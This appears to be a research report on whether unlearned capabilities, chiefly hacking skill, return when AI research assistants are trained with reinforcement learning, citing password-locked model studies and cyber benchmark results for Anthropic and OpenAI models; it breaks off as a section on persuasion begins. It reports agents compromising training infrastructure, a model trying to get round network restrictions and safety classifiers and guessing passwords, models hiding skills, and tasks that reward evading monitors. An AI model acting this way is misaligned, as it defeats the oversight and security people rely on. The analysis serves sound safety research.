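GRPO often includes a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of a fixed reference copy. If a laboratory used the assistant with the capability removed as the reference, the penalty would make the capability slightly less likely to return. But the penalty would apply only to outputs on the training tasks, and the capability could return without changing those outputs.

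### Techniques too rare to reward

If a technique appears in a share p of attempts, the chance that a group of 16 contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

A technique used in 0.1% of attempts appears in about 1.6% of groups, while one used in 5% of attempts appears in about 56%. So once training has made a rare technique somewhat more common, many more groups contain it and the increase can speed up. Training does not increase the use of a technique that never appears, even if it would have been useful.

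A long training run can reinforce even rare techniques. Over 10,000 groups, a technique used in 0.1% of attempts would appear in about 160 groups, which could be enough for training to start reinforcing it. A technique used in a millionth of attempts would have only about a 15% chance of appearing. Further training may therefore restore a technique that the assistant still uses occasionally, but not one that was almost completely removed, so the developer needs to know how often the assistant still uses it.

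In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to try to make models forget well-known algorithms. They rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. At first the models nearly always revealed it, so most rewards were zero and training had few successes to reinforce. They solved this by first fine-tuning the models on example answers that declined to explain the algorithm. If an assistant's training includes a similar step with examples that use a removed skill, a developer can't count on that skill staying at zero.

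Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the unlearned models could rebuild the algorithms. They used three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and removed 20 algorithms one at a time. Each model got programming problems with time limits that required an efficient method. It could run code, and after a failure a copy of the same model commented on what had gone wrong. Without hints, all three models failed to rebuild the same nine of the 20 algorithms, including Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, in 128 trials each.

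Other algorithms came back easily, even when answers to direct questions suggested they were gone. After one model had unlearned Huffman coding, a way of compressing data, 98% of its answers to direct questions revealed nothing about the method, but it still rebuilt the method in 94% of trials. It isn't clear whether the model worked the method out again or had kept it in a form that the questions didn't detect. Reinforcement learning could strengthen the skill in either case, so a developer should test for a removed skill with tasks that need it as well as with questions about it.

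The nine failures are weaker evidence than they look. With no successes in 128 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, and at that rate nearly a third of groups of 16 would contain a success. Feedback raised one model's average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1% when the model commented on its own failures, and to 36.6% when a stronger model did, but the model still rebuilt only ten of the algorithms in each case. Error messages and test results might similarly help a research assistant succeed more often at tasks it can already sometimes do.

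Detailed hints had a larger effect. Given a step-by-step description, two of the models rebuilt every algorithm at least once, and the largest model's success rate on Strassen's method rose from 0% to 88%. If a training task's documentation explains a technique, it could likewise help a model get its first successes.

Larger models could probably rebuild more without hints. OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model in October 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). An assistant that capable might reinvent techniques that these much smaller models never found.

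### Password-locked models

To test directly whether reinforcement learning can bring back a hidden skill, an experimenter has to know that the model has the skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, ensured this by training models to do well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the full skill without the password.

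The first experiments used fine-tuning on correct solutions. On tasks with long answers, such as coding or mathematics, a single worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exams required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole solution.

The recovery also spread between subjects. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models on 512 solutions from one branch of mathematics, and performance on the other branches returned as fully as if the solutions had come from all of them. Training on some exam subjects unlocked others, though less evenly. In a model locked on both code and mathematics, training on either also improved performance on the other. This worked even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

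When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a subject they had left out of the locking, the training was not very effective at unlocking the other subjects. The lock had also spread to that subject. A laboratory that removed only hacking from a research assistant and then trained it on data analysis would be in roughly this position, so the easy transfer between locked subjects may exaggerate the risk that hacking returns.

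The researchers then trained the model with rewards instead of solutions. In one method, expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best attempts, and they repeated this 50 times. In the other, the model produced pairs of solutions, and they trained it to prefer the better of each pair. Both methods recovered most of the hidden skill in writing code and in explaining the errors in a program.

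Mathematical ability recovered much less when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model that is very poor at mathematics. The locked model rarely produced a correct solution, so training had little to reward. A model locked to produce random text did not recover. These results closely match the arithmetic of groups, since the models all had the skill and their initial success rate determined whether training could recover it.

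Training on correct solutions in one subject also restored skill in others, but Greenblatt and colleagues did not test whether training on rewards does the same. They rewarded the models for the same kind of task they had locked, which is like rewarding an assistant for hacking after its hacking ability has been removed. Password locks are also easier to undo than many removals would be, because the skill is intact and the model uses it whenever the password appears. In a test with very small models, those locked from the start of training could be unlocked too, but they needed two to four times as much data as those locked afterwards by fine-tuning.

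### New ability or more reliable ability

A properly deleted skill should stay deleted if reinforcement learning only makes a model better at using abilities it already has. If reinforcement learning can create new abilities, the skill may return even when the pretraining data was filtered to keep it out. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the first view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

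One study compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about nine percentage points higher for an original model with 32 billion parameters than for its trained version. As training went on, success on a single attempt rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

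With enough attempts, a model can guess the answer to a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers. For each model, they read the solutions to the 25 school mathematics problems that it could solve but got right less than 5% of the time. The original model had at least one soundly reasoned solution to 24 of its problems, and the trained model to 23. With enough attempts, the original models also overtook the trained ones in code, where guessing a program that passes every test is close to impossible. The original models already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions.

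A developer can apply the same measure to a removed skill before training begins. A technique that appears in 0.1% of attempts will probably not show up in a test with ten attempts per task, but it has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 1,024. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 attempts without it. Running that many attempts on long research tasks would be expensive, but it would cost much less than discovering the skill after months of training.

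Yue and colleagues got their results from fairly short training on problems with a single final answer. They expected that longer training, better exploration, and tasks in which the model acts repeatedly in an environment might produce new abilities, and research work has all of these features. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can teach a model to do things it couldn't do before training. A curriculum orders tasks, typically from easy to hard, so that each stage prepares the model to succeed at the next often enough to learn from the rewards. Ordinary research work could accidentally form a curriculum for hacking, from reading error logs to tracing crashes to understanding how a faulty program handles memory.

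The dispute also matters less for safety than it might seem. A model that succeeds at each step of a ten-step intrusion half the time completes the attack about once in a thousand tries. If training on research tasks raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the attack about 60% of the time. For practical purposes it has learned to break into systems, even though it has gained no new ability by Yue and colleagues' measure.

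On the other hand, Yue and colleagues' finding that coverage shrinks could help the developer. If reinforcement learning concentrates a model on methods that earn rewards, the model may use a dormant skill that earns none even less often. But they measured the shrinkage on the kinds of problem they trained on, so it may not extend to hacking.

### Side effects on the weights

A removed skill could return even if no research task rewards it, because training changes weights that the removal also changed. After the unlearning method RMU had lowered a model's biology score, fine-tuning on school mathematics restored 92% of the loss. Reinforcement learning on the same problems could restore a different amount, depending on how its weight changes differ from those of fine-tuning.

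*Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning directly. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,048 school mathematics problems, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on the same problems. The two versions scored about the same on held-out problems, 74.6% and 73.4%, so a difference in mathematical ability can't explain much of what follows.

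| Step | Average change in the log-probability of each token | Share of tokens that became more likely | Share of the weight change outside the original weights' main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +0.4477 | 73% | 99.98% |
| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | −0.0002 | 40% | 99.98% |

Fine-tuning made the tokens in the test text about 56% more likely on average. Reinforcement learning made some tokens more likely and others less, but did not change the average. A second model showed the same pattern, but weaker. Fine-tuning changed weights mostly outside the leading directions, just as much as reinforcement learning did, though some earlier work had suggested this pattern for reinforcement learning. The measure may not distinguish the methods at all, because a random change to a large matrix would also lie mostly outside a few leading directions.

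Zhou and colleagues used these differences to remove mathematical reasoning from the model trained by reinforcement learning. They did not remove a skill before applying reinforcement learning, so their comparison gives only indirect evidence about whether removed skills return. A method that shifts probability between alternatives, rather than raising the probability of everything in the training text, should disturb unrelated parts of the model less.

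Studies of forgetting partly support this, since a model that regains an unlearned skill has, in effect, forgotten its unlearning. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), a model that handles images and text learned a series of tasks. It lost an average of 4.4 points on earlier tasks with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.4 with GRPO. For a larger model, the losses were 7.1 and 0.2.

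The penalty for drifting from the reference copy probably contributed. When the model reasoned before answering, GRPO with the penalty raised scores on three general tests by 0.8 to 2.1 points. Without the penalty, one score barely changed and the other two fell by 2.3 and 12.4 points. The penalty helped less consistently when the model answered directly.

Forgetting was worse over a longer series of tasks. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained with plain GRPO lost about 20 points on earlier tasks over a series of ten, while those trained with a modified version lost fewer than five. Months of research training would resemble this series more than the short one, and over that time even small side effects could gradually undo a shallow removal such as RMU. Both studies measured the loss of learned skills,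 though, and an unlearning edit may be easier or harder to disturb.

### Copying a stronger model's solutions

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, so that it succeeds often enough at first for rewards to be useful. This fine-tuning can itself restore a removed skill, because the solutions come from another model, which may never have had the skill removed.

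Yue and colleagues found that models trained on a stronger model's solutions often solved problems that they could not solve before, even with many attempts. Reinforcement learning did not have this effect in their tests. If an assistant with capabilities removed is trained on an intact model's solutions to debugging tasks, it may learn ways of probing a program that it would never have tried itself. Later reinforcement learning can then make it use those methods often.

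Training on a weak teacher's solutions can also restore some of a model's hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their password-locked models on solutions by Llama-7B, many of them wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B, though still below their own full ability. Fine-tuning on solutions of middling quality before reinforcement learning often recovered the skill in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

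The choice of teacher also affects how much prior knowledge the model forgets during training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) compared fine-tuning on three kinds of answers. Bare answers without reasoning caused the most forgetting, GPT-4o's worked solutions caused less, and solutions from a model trained with GRPO caused the least. The GRPO-trained model's solutions were already fairly probable under the model being fine-tuned, so learning them required smaller changes.

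A laboratory could therefore take its starting solutions from the stripped assistant, keeping only those that pass the tests. The assistant would learn nothing from another model's knowledge of hacking, and its weights would probably change less. But it would start with fewer solutions to hard tasks, which is why developers copy from stronger models. As a compromise, the laboratory could copy from a stronger model after removing the skill from it too. This might work, since Lee and colleagues found that new networks distilled from an unlearned model relearned the removed skill slowly.

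### What research work consists of

The risk from rewards depends on which skills the tasks exercise. Laboratories publish little about the tasks they train on, but they describe the work their agents perform, which is a reasonable guide to what they want agents to be good at. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) classifies its researchers' use of coding agents into six phases, using a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI. The last column of the table below is inference, because OpenAI doesn't break the phases down into individual skills.

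| Phase | Work it covers | Likely overlap with cyber skill |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Little; closer to strategy |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Little, unless the research concerns security |
| Build | Code and datasets | Finding memory errors in low-level code |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Managing servers, networks and access rights |
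| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Reading unfamiliar code, sometimes compiled programs (binaries) without their source |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Little; closer to persuasion |

Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category of the agents' work in January 2026. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. OpenAI's staff say the agents are especially good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers. High-level planning remained a very small part of the work. So the growth has been largest in tasks that overlap fairly strongly with hacking, and smallest in planning, the phase closest to strategy.

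A second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often the agents succeed without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those taking four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. The estimated success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

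That 25% leaves a lot of room for improvement but is high enough to supply rewards. If a laboratory turned such work into training tasks on which the agent succeeded a quarter of the time, about 99% of groups of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures. Serving code is also close to security work, because it handles outside requests, manages memory on many machines and controls who may use those machines.

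In one kind of memory error, a program writes past the end of the space set aside for some data. To fix it, an agent has to find an input that triggers the crash and work out what the program overwrote. An attacker starts in the same way, then looks for an input that overwrites something useful. Reinforcement learning on repairs would reward the shared steps but not the last one. Similarly, an agent that manages servers has to learn how machines recognise and trust one another, which an intruder also needs to know, but it gets no reward for abusing that trust.

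A badly secured training environment could accidentally reward the last steps. Suppose an agent needs a file in a directory it isn't allowed to open. If one of 16 attempts gets around the restriction and finishes the task while the others fail, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of 3.9. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and the company paused some reinforcement learning while it secured its training environments.

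A laboratory could make such attempts less common by scoring them as failures, but only if its monitoring catches them. Even then, the penalty, like refusal training, would teach the agent not to use the skill in training but would not remove it.

Safety research makes the problem harder. According to EconoTimes, the work OpenAI's researchers put into safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracks. A task that tests whether a monitor can be evaded, for example, directly rewards the assistant for finding ways to evade it. If a laboratory trained one general assistant on all its research, these tasks would teach it some of the skills that the removal was meant to take out. Using separate assistants for safety research, as Roger proposed, would avoid this, provided the laboratory did not later train the general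 assistant on their solutions.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to apply reinforcement learning on research or coding tasks to an unlearned model and then test for the removed skill. Greenblatt and colleagues rewarded models directly for the hidden skill. Zhao and colleagues removed algorithms but tested for their return only by prompting. Records of released models, such as Anthropic's, can show whether cyber skill grew without training aimed at it, but not whether a removed skill would have come back.

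A small version of this experiment would need little compute. A researcher could take the small model from which Lee and colleagues removed multiplication and division, give it word problems and reward only the final answer. Multiplication would never appear in the training material, but using it would make many problems quicker and more reliable to solve, much as a hacking technique might help with a research task. The researcher could compare a model that had only undergone unlearning, a new network trained to copy that model, and a model that had never seen multiplication.

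Measuring the success rate on multiplication over thousands of attempts before training, and again at intervals, would show how low the initial rate has to be before rewards can no longer restore the skill. Training on a second set of problems that need only addition would show whether multiplication can return without being rewarded. If it did, the cause would have to be training's side effects on the weights.

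## Cyber skill in released models that were not trained on cyber tasks

Nobody has published that experiment, but three large models give a rough idea of what ordinary training does to hacking skill. Anthropic released them in 2026 after trying to limit their cyber skill, and measured how well each could find and exploit security flaws. For the two later models, it only left cyber tasks out of training, so any skill they gained was newly learned rather than recovered. This still matters to a laboratory that has removed a skill, because even a thorough removal can't prevent a model from learning the skill in later training.

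### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, nine days after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company let only selected partners use it. In the Opus 4.7 announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had tried during training to "differentially reduce" these abilities, which presumably means reducing cyber skill more than other skills. It didn't describe the method or report how well it worked. In *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, an ITPro news story, Bathgate could not remember another developer trying to weaken one of its own leading models.

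Anthropic took a simpler approach with its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 (released in May) and Opus 5 (released in July). According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, it "intentionally avoided" training either model on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still became much better at them, which Anthropic attributes to its greater general ability. Anthropic did not mention cyber training when it launched Opus 4.8, so the claim about that model relies on a sentence published two months later.

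Leaving cyber tasks out of training is a much weaker measure than filtering the pretraining data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the safety report released with the model, describes how the company cleaned the training data but does not mention removing security material. The data run up to May 2026, so Opus 5 was probably trained on many vulnerability reports, perhaps including Anthropic's own account of what Mythos Preview had found.

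Opus 5 was also trained on data generated by other models, which Anthropic does not name. If Mythos Preview was one of them, Opus 5 could have picked up some of its hacking habits. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article, lists Opus 5's size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic's definition of a cyber task is also unclear. Repairing a memory error in a browser, for example, could be classed as either ordinary software engineering or security work.

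### Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on the same tests

Anthropic gave both Opus models and Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, the same four tests. It switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the scores reflect what the models can do without that blocking.

- **OSS-Fuzz** gives a model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects and asks it to find a flaw without hints and exploit it as far as it can.
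- **Firefox 147** gives a model a collection of crashes in an old version of the browser and asks it to turn one into a working exploit, meaning an attack that makes the program run the attacker's own code.
- **ExploitBench** asks for exploits of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards points for 16 intermediate steps as well as for complete exploits.
- **CyScenarioBench**, from the security company Irregular, simulates attacks that require several dependent stages, on networks with monitoring software and simulated employees.

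To compare the tests, one can calculate how much of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 had disappeared by the time of Opus 5:

share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

For Firefox this is 43.6 points out of 79.6, or 55%.

| Test | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
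| ExploitBench | Complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147 | Trials with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench | Average share of attempts solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model took full control | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Opus 4.8 almost never completed an exploit on ExploitBench, but two months later Opus 5 completed one in about a quarter of its runs. Cyber skill rose sharply despite whatever Anthropic left out of training.

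Opus 5 came closest to Mythos 5 in the early stages of an attack and trailed it mostly in completing exploits. On Firefox, Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of trials, compared with 68.8% for Opus 4.8 and 90.0% for Mythos 5, which closes 87% of the gap between those two models. It also closes 87% of the gap on ExploitBench when intermediate steps are counted instead of complete exploits.

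That is roughly what one would expect if the skill came from ordinary programming, since debugging gives practice in the early steps of an attack but hardly any in the last. The missing part is also the more dangerous one. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that they were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits and join them into complete attacks.

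The shares are imprecise. With 250 Firefox trials, sampling error alone gives the 55% a range of about 47% to 63%, and the true uncertainty is larger because many trials use the same crashes. The last row of the table compares just four successes with 13. Anthropic's version of CyScenarioBench has only nine challenges, so a model that goes from never solving one challenge to always solving it gains 11 points, more than the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

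Some of the improvement on Firefox could also come from memory. Mozilla had fixed those flaws in the next version of the browser, and Opus 5's training data ran late enough to include public discussion of the fixes. Memory can't explain the gains on CyScenarioBench, whose scenarios Irregular wrote from scratch and keeps private.

### A possible ceiling on finding flaws

The 99% figure needs the most caution, because about 80% may be the highest score a model can get on OSS-Fuzz. Mythos Preview had some success on 76.7% of targets, Opus 5 on 79.4% and Mythos 5 on 80.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a stronger model released in September, gives 78.7%. Yet the number of targets these models fully took over ranged from four to 17. If the remaining fifth of the targets are nearly impossible for every model, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would score about the same even if one were much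 better at finding difficult flaws.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It reports that no benchmark for finding flaws in source code still left the best models room to improve, though OSS-Fuzz perhaps came closest. It also gives some evidence that models were good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. When the maintainers of curl, which is very heavily checked software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, apparently because other AI tools had already caught the rest.

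So Opus 5 may have matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws partly because finding them is the easier skill, which models acquire first. But the ceiling doesn't cast doubt on the rise from 38.5% to 79.4%, and it may mean the rise understates how much Opus 5 improved.

### Equal at research, behind at exploits

The comparison with Mythos 5 is relevant to research assistants mainly because Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are about equally good at AI research. On Anthropic's general index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, Opus 5 scores 162.1 and Mythos 5 scores 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Which model does better depends on the research task. Opus 5 made an already optimised training program about 14 times faster, compared with about eight times for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did better at writing a compiler, passing 85% of the complex tests, compared with 81% for Opus 5.

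Leaving out cyber tasks may have limited Opus 5's ability to develop exploits without weakening its research ability. In its launch post, Anthropic mentions both the omission and the gap, but does not claim that one caused the other. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* goes further and presents the gap as a deliberate result of Anthropic's training choices. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, also partly attributes it to the missing cyber training.

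Opus 5 also trails Mythos 5 outside security, which suggests a different cause. Anthropic asked each model to plan a 24-hour protein-design project and deliver 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one of its two attempts and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Building an exploit is also long, open-ended work in which each step depends on the last. On ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into exploits, Anthropic says Opus 5 approaches Mythos 5 when the models have two hours, but does not say this about six hours.

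The models probably differ in size as well. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, costs twice as much to use as Opus 5, though price is a poor guide to size. Anthropic had also earlier described the Mythos models as a new class above Opus. A larger model might well be better at long chains of exact steps, whatever tasks it was trained on.

### How the Mythos models got their skill

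The omission can explain the gap only if Mythos 5 had training that Opus 5 lacked. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests that Mythos 5 may not have had such training. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have its cybersecurity abilities, which were "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements help the model both repair and exploit flaws.

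This is a weaker statement than the one about Opus 5. The company says it deliberately kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training, but a company can truthfully deny training a model to write exploits even if its coding tasks included some security exercises. Neither the Opus 5 launch post nor the cyber section of the Opus 5 card describes what cyber training, if any, Mythos 5 received. The difference in training could therefore be anything from large to almost none.

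Mythos Preview completed an exploit in 70.8% of Firefox trials, against 52.4% for Opus 5. If Mythos Preview got its skill from general training, then general training can produce more exploit skill than Opus 5 has. In that case, a laboratory couldn't rely on leaving cyber tasks out of training to keep the next Opus model at Opus 5's level.

Models were also better at finding flaws than at exploiting them before cyber tasks were omitted from training. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6, the model before Anthropic's first announced attempt to limit cyber skill, was already good at finding and fixing flaws but turned the Firefox flaws into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Opus 5 may be at a later stage of the same progression, still better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

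But Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have the same research ability and different exploit skill, which would not be expected if exploit skill simply followed general ability. Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 as comparable to or slightly stronger than both models in AI research, yet it completed 222 exploits on ExploitBench, 90 more than Mythos 5, and succeeded in 98% of Firefox trials. Either something in its training favoured cyber skill, or exploit skill can rise steeply when research ability barely changes. In the second case, equal research scores are weak evidence that missing cyber tasks explain the remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

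### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, ran an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks. Opus 5 came closer to the Mythos models in these tests than in Anthropic's exploit tests. Anthropic reprints the institute's findings in the system card.

Opus 5 completed the whole attack on a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts, a result comparable to those of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On a similar network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. Only Mythos Preview has completed the attack on the third network, which simulates an industrial control system, but Opus 5 got further on average than Mythos 5. The institute judged all three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected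 company networks once they were inside.

These attacks take many steps, so the results count against the idea that Opus 5 falls behind whenever a task is long. They are also hard to reconcile with the 41% from CyScenarioBench. The tests' different obstacles may explain this. The institute's networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software, wrong settings and reused passwords, and nobody responds when the attacker sets off an alarm. Someone who is good at managing servers already knows most of what these attacks require. CyScenarioBench has monitoring that reacts, and Anthropic's other tests require the model to build a new exploit.

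CyScenarioBench scores are also unstable. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's June scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Opus 4.8, which are eight to ten points below the July scores. The July scores come from a subset of nine challenges, so Anthropic may have used a different set in June. The gap calculation is therefore least certain for multi-stage attacks.

### Other developers' models

Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggest that the growth extends beyond Anthropic's models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the institute's results on expert-level hacking problems: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also completed the simulated company attack in two of ten attempts, becoming the second model to do so after Mythos Preview.

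The Decoder reports that the institute sees a broader trend of hacking ability emerging as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. This gives Anthropic's explanation some support, but the institute's scores measure what a finished model can do and can't show which tasks the developer trained it on.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of building exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The two models scored the same in some early comparisons, partly because those used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview. Two other capable models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, scored zero on CyScenarioBench, so general ability doesn't automatically produce skill at multi-stage hacking, at least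 at the level those models had reached.

### From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8

Opus 4.7 is the only one of these models whose cyber skill Anthropic tried to reduce. If that skill returned in a later model, it would be more direct evidence that removed capabilities can return than the growth in Opus 5's cyber skill is.

The reduction seems to have had some effect. Anthropic presented Opus 4.7 as notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, but its cyber scores barely changed. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions, Opus 4.6 scored 74% and Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%. Both rarely completed a Firefox exploit. The effect can't have been large, since Opus 4.7 solved almost half of the UK institute's expert-level problems, only a few points fewer than GPT-5.4.

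Six weeks later, most of the scores had risen. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Firefox 147, at least partial progress | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |
| ExploitBench, steps completed out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |

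OSS-Fuzz is the exception. Anthropic found the two Opus models roughly equal there, and the older one got further on its best targets.

If Anthropic made Opus 4.8 by training Opus 4.7 further, a skill it had deliberately reduced would have risen again during training without cyber tasks. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 "builds on Opus 4.7", but that may mean only that it is the next product in the line. The company could instead have started from an earlier version of the weights and not repeated the reduction. Or the reduction could have lasted while Opus 4.8 learned new cyber skills.

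A recovered fraction would help to separate these cases, but calculating it requires the score Opus 4.7 would have had without the reduction, which Anthropic has not reported. Anthropic could probably work out that score, because it keeps versions of its models from different points in training. It could run the cyber tests on the versions just before and just after the reduction, and on each later one, to see whether the skill came back gradually under ordinary training.

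### What leaving tasks out can achieve

Leaving cyber tasks out of training does not stop a model from getting better at finding flaws as it gets better at programming. A laboratory would have little reason to want that, because an assistant has to find flaws in code to do much of its job. Anthropic accepted this with Opus 5 and lets every customer use the model to look for flaws in source code. It blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, penetration testing and the writing of exploits.

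Leaving cyber tasks out of training might delay the more dangerous skill of building exploits, but the delay looks short. Opus 5 came out three and a half months after Mythos Preview and slightly outperformed it on two of Anthropic's measures, any success on OSS-Fuzz and steps completed on ExploitBench. It was still well behind in complete Firefox exploits and in full takeovers on OSS-Fuzz. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the industry trend would not have reached Mythos Preview's level until about November. Opus 5 came near that level in July, so it may have been ahead of the trend even without training on cyber tasks.

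A lower success rate also gives little protection against an attacker that can keep trying. If Opus 5 completes a Firefox exploit in 52.4% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in three tries 89% of the time, about as often as Mythos 5 does in one. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because some starting points are harder than others, so 89% is an upper estimate. Leaving cyber tasks out of training gives more protection where an attacker gets only one chance, for example on a network that shuts it out after the first alarm.

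The scores may also understate what Opus 5 could do after a little fine-tuning. Anthropic does not report fine-tuning it on cyber tasks before the tests. In the password-lock experiments, a single worked solution often recovered most of a hidden coding skill, and a model that already makes partial progress in 87% of Firefox trials may need very little training to complete more of them. A laboratory could test this by briefly training a copy of Opus 5 on exploit tasks. If the copy soon matched Mythos 5, omitting cyber tasks from the original training would have left Opus 5 with a latent skill that brief training could bring out.

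For a laboratory that removes hacking from an assistant, Opus 5 is a rough equivalent of the never-taught model in a relearning experiment. Its skill at cyber tasks rose without deliberate practice. But its pretraining data covered security, so it started with knowledge that a properly filtered model would lack. Part of its improvement may have come from learning to use that knowledge, so a filtered assistant might improve more slowly, particularly at exploits.

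Some of the behaviour that worries laboratories doesn't depend on sophisticated exploits. When Anthropic's staff used Opus 5 for their own work, the model occasionally tried to get round network restrictions or safety classifiers to finish a task. After an accidental logout, one intermediate version tried to get back into a service by guessing common passwords. Anthropic found such attempts in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored, about the same rate as for Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5 was much better at building exploits.

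## Persuasion and strategic skill

The unlearning experiments mostly tested knowledge of facts, along with a few skills such as Korean and multiplication. None removed persuasion or strategy from a model, so the evidence on whether a research assistant would regain those skills is indirect. It comes mainly from studies of what makes models persuasive, and from a business simulation in which one model did much worse after Anthropic dropped part of its training.

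Persuasion here means changing people's views or actions. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, and comparing two groups:

persuasive effect = average agreement after a persuasive conversation − average agreement in a control group

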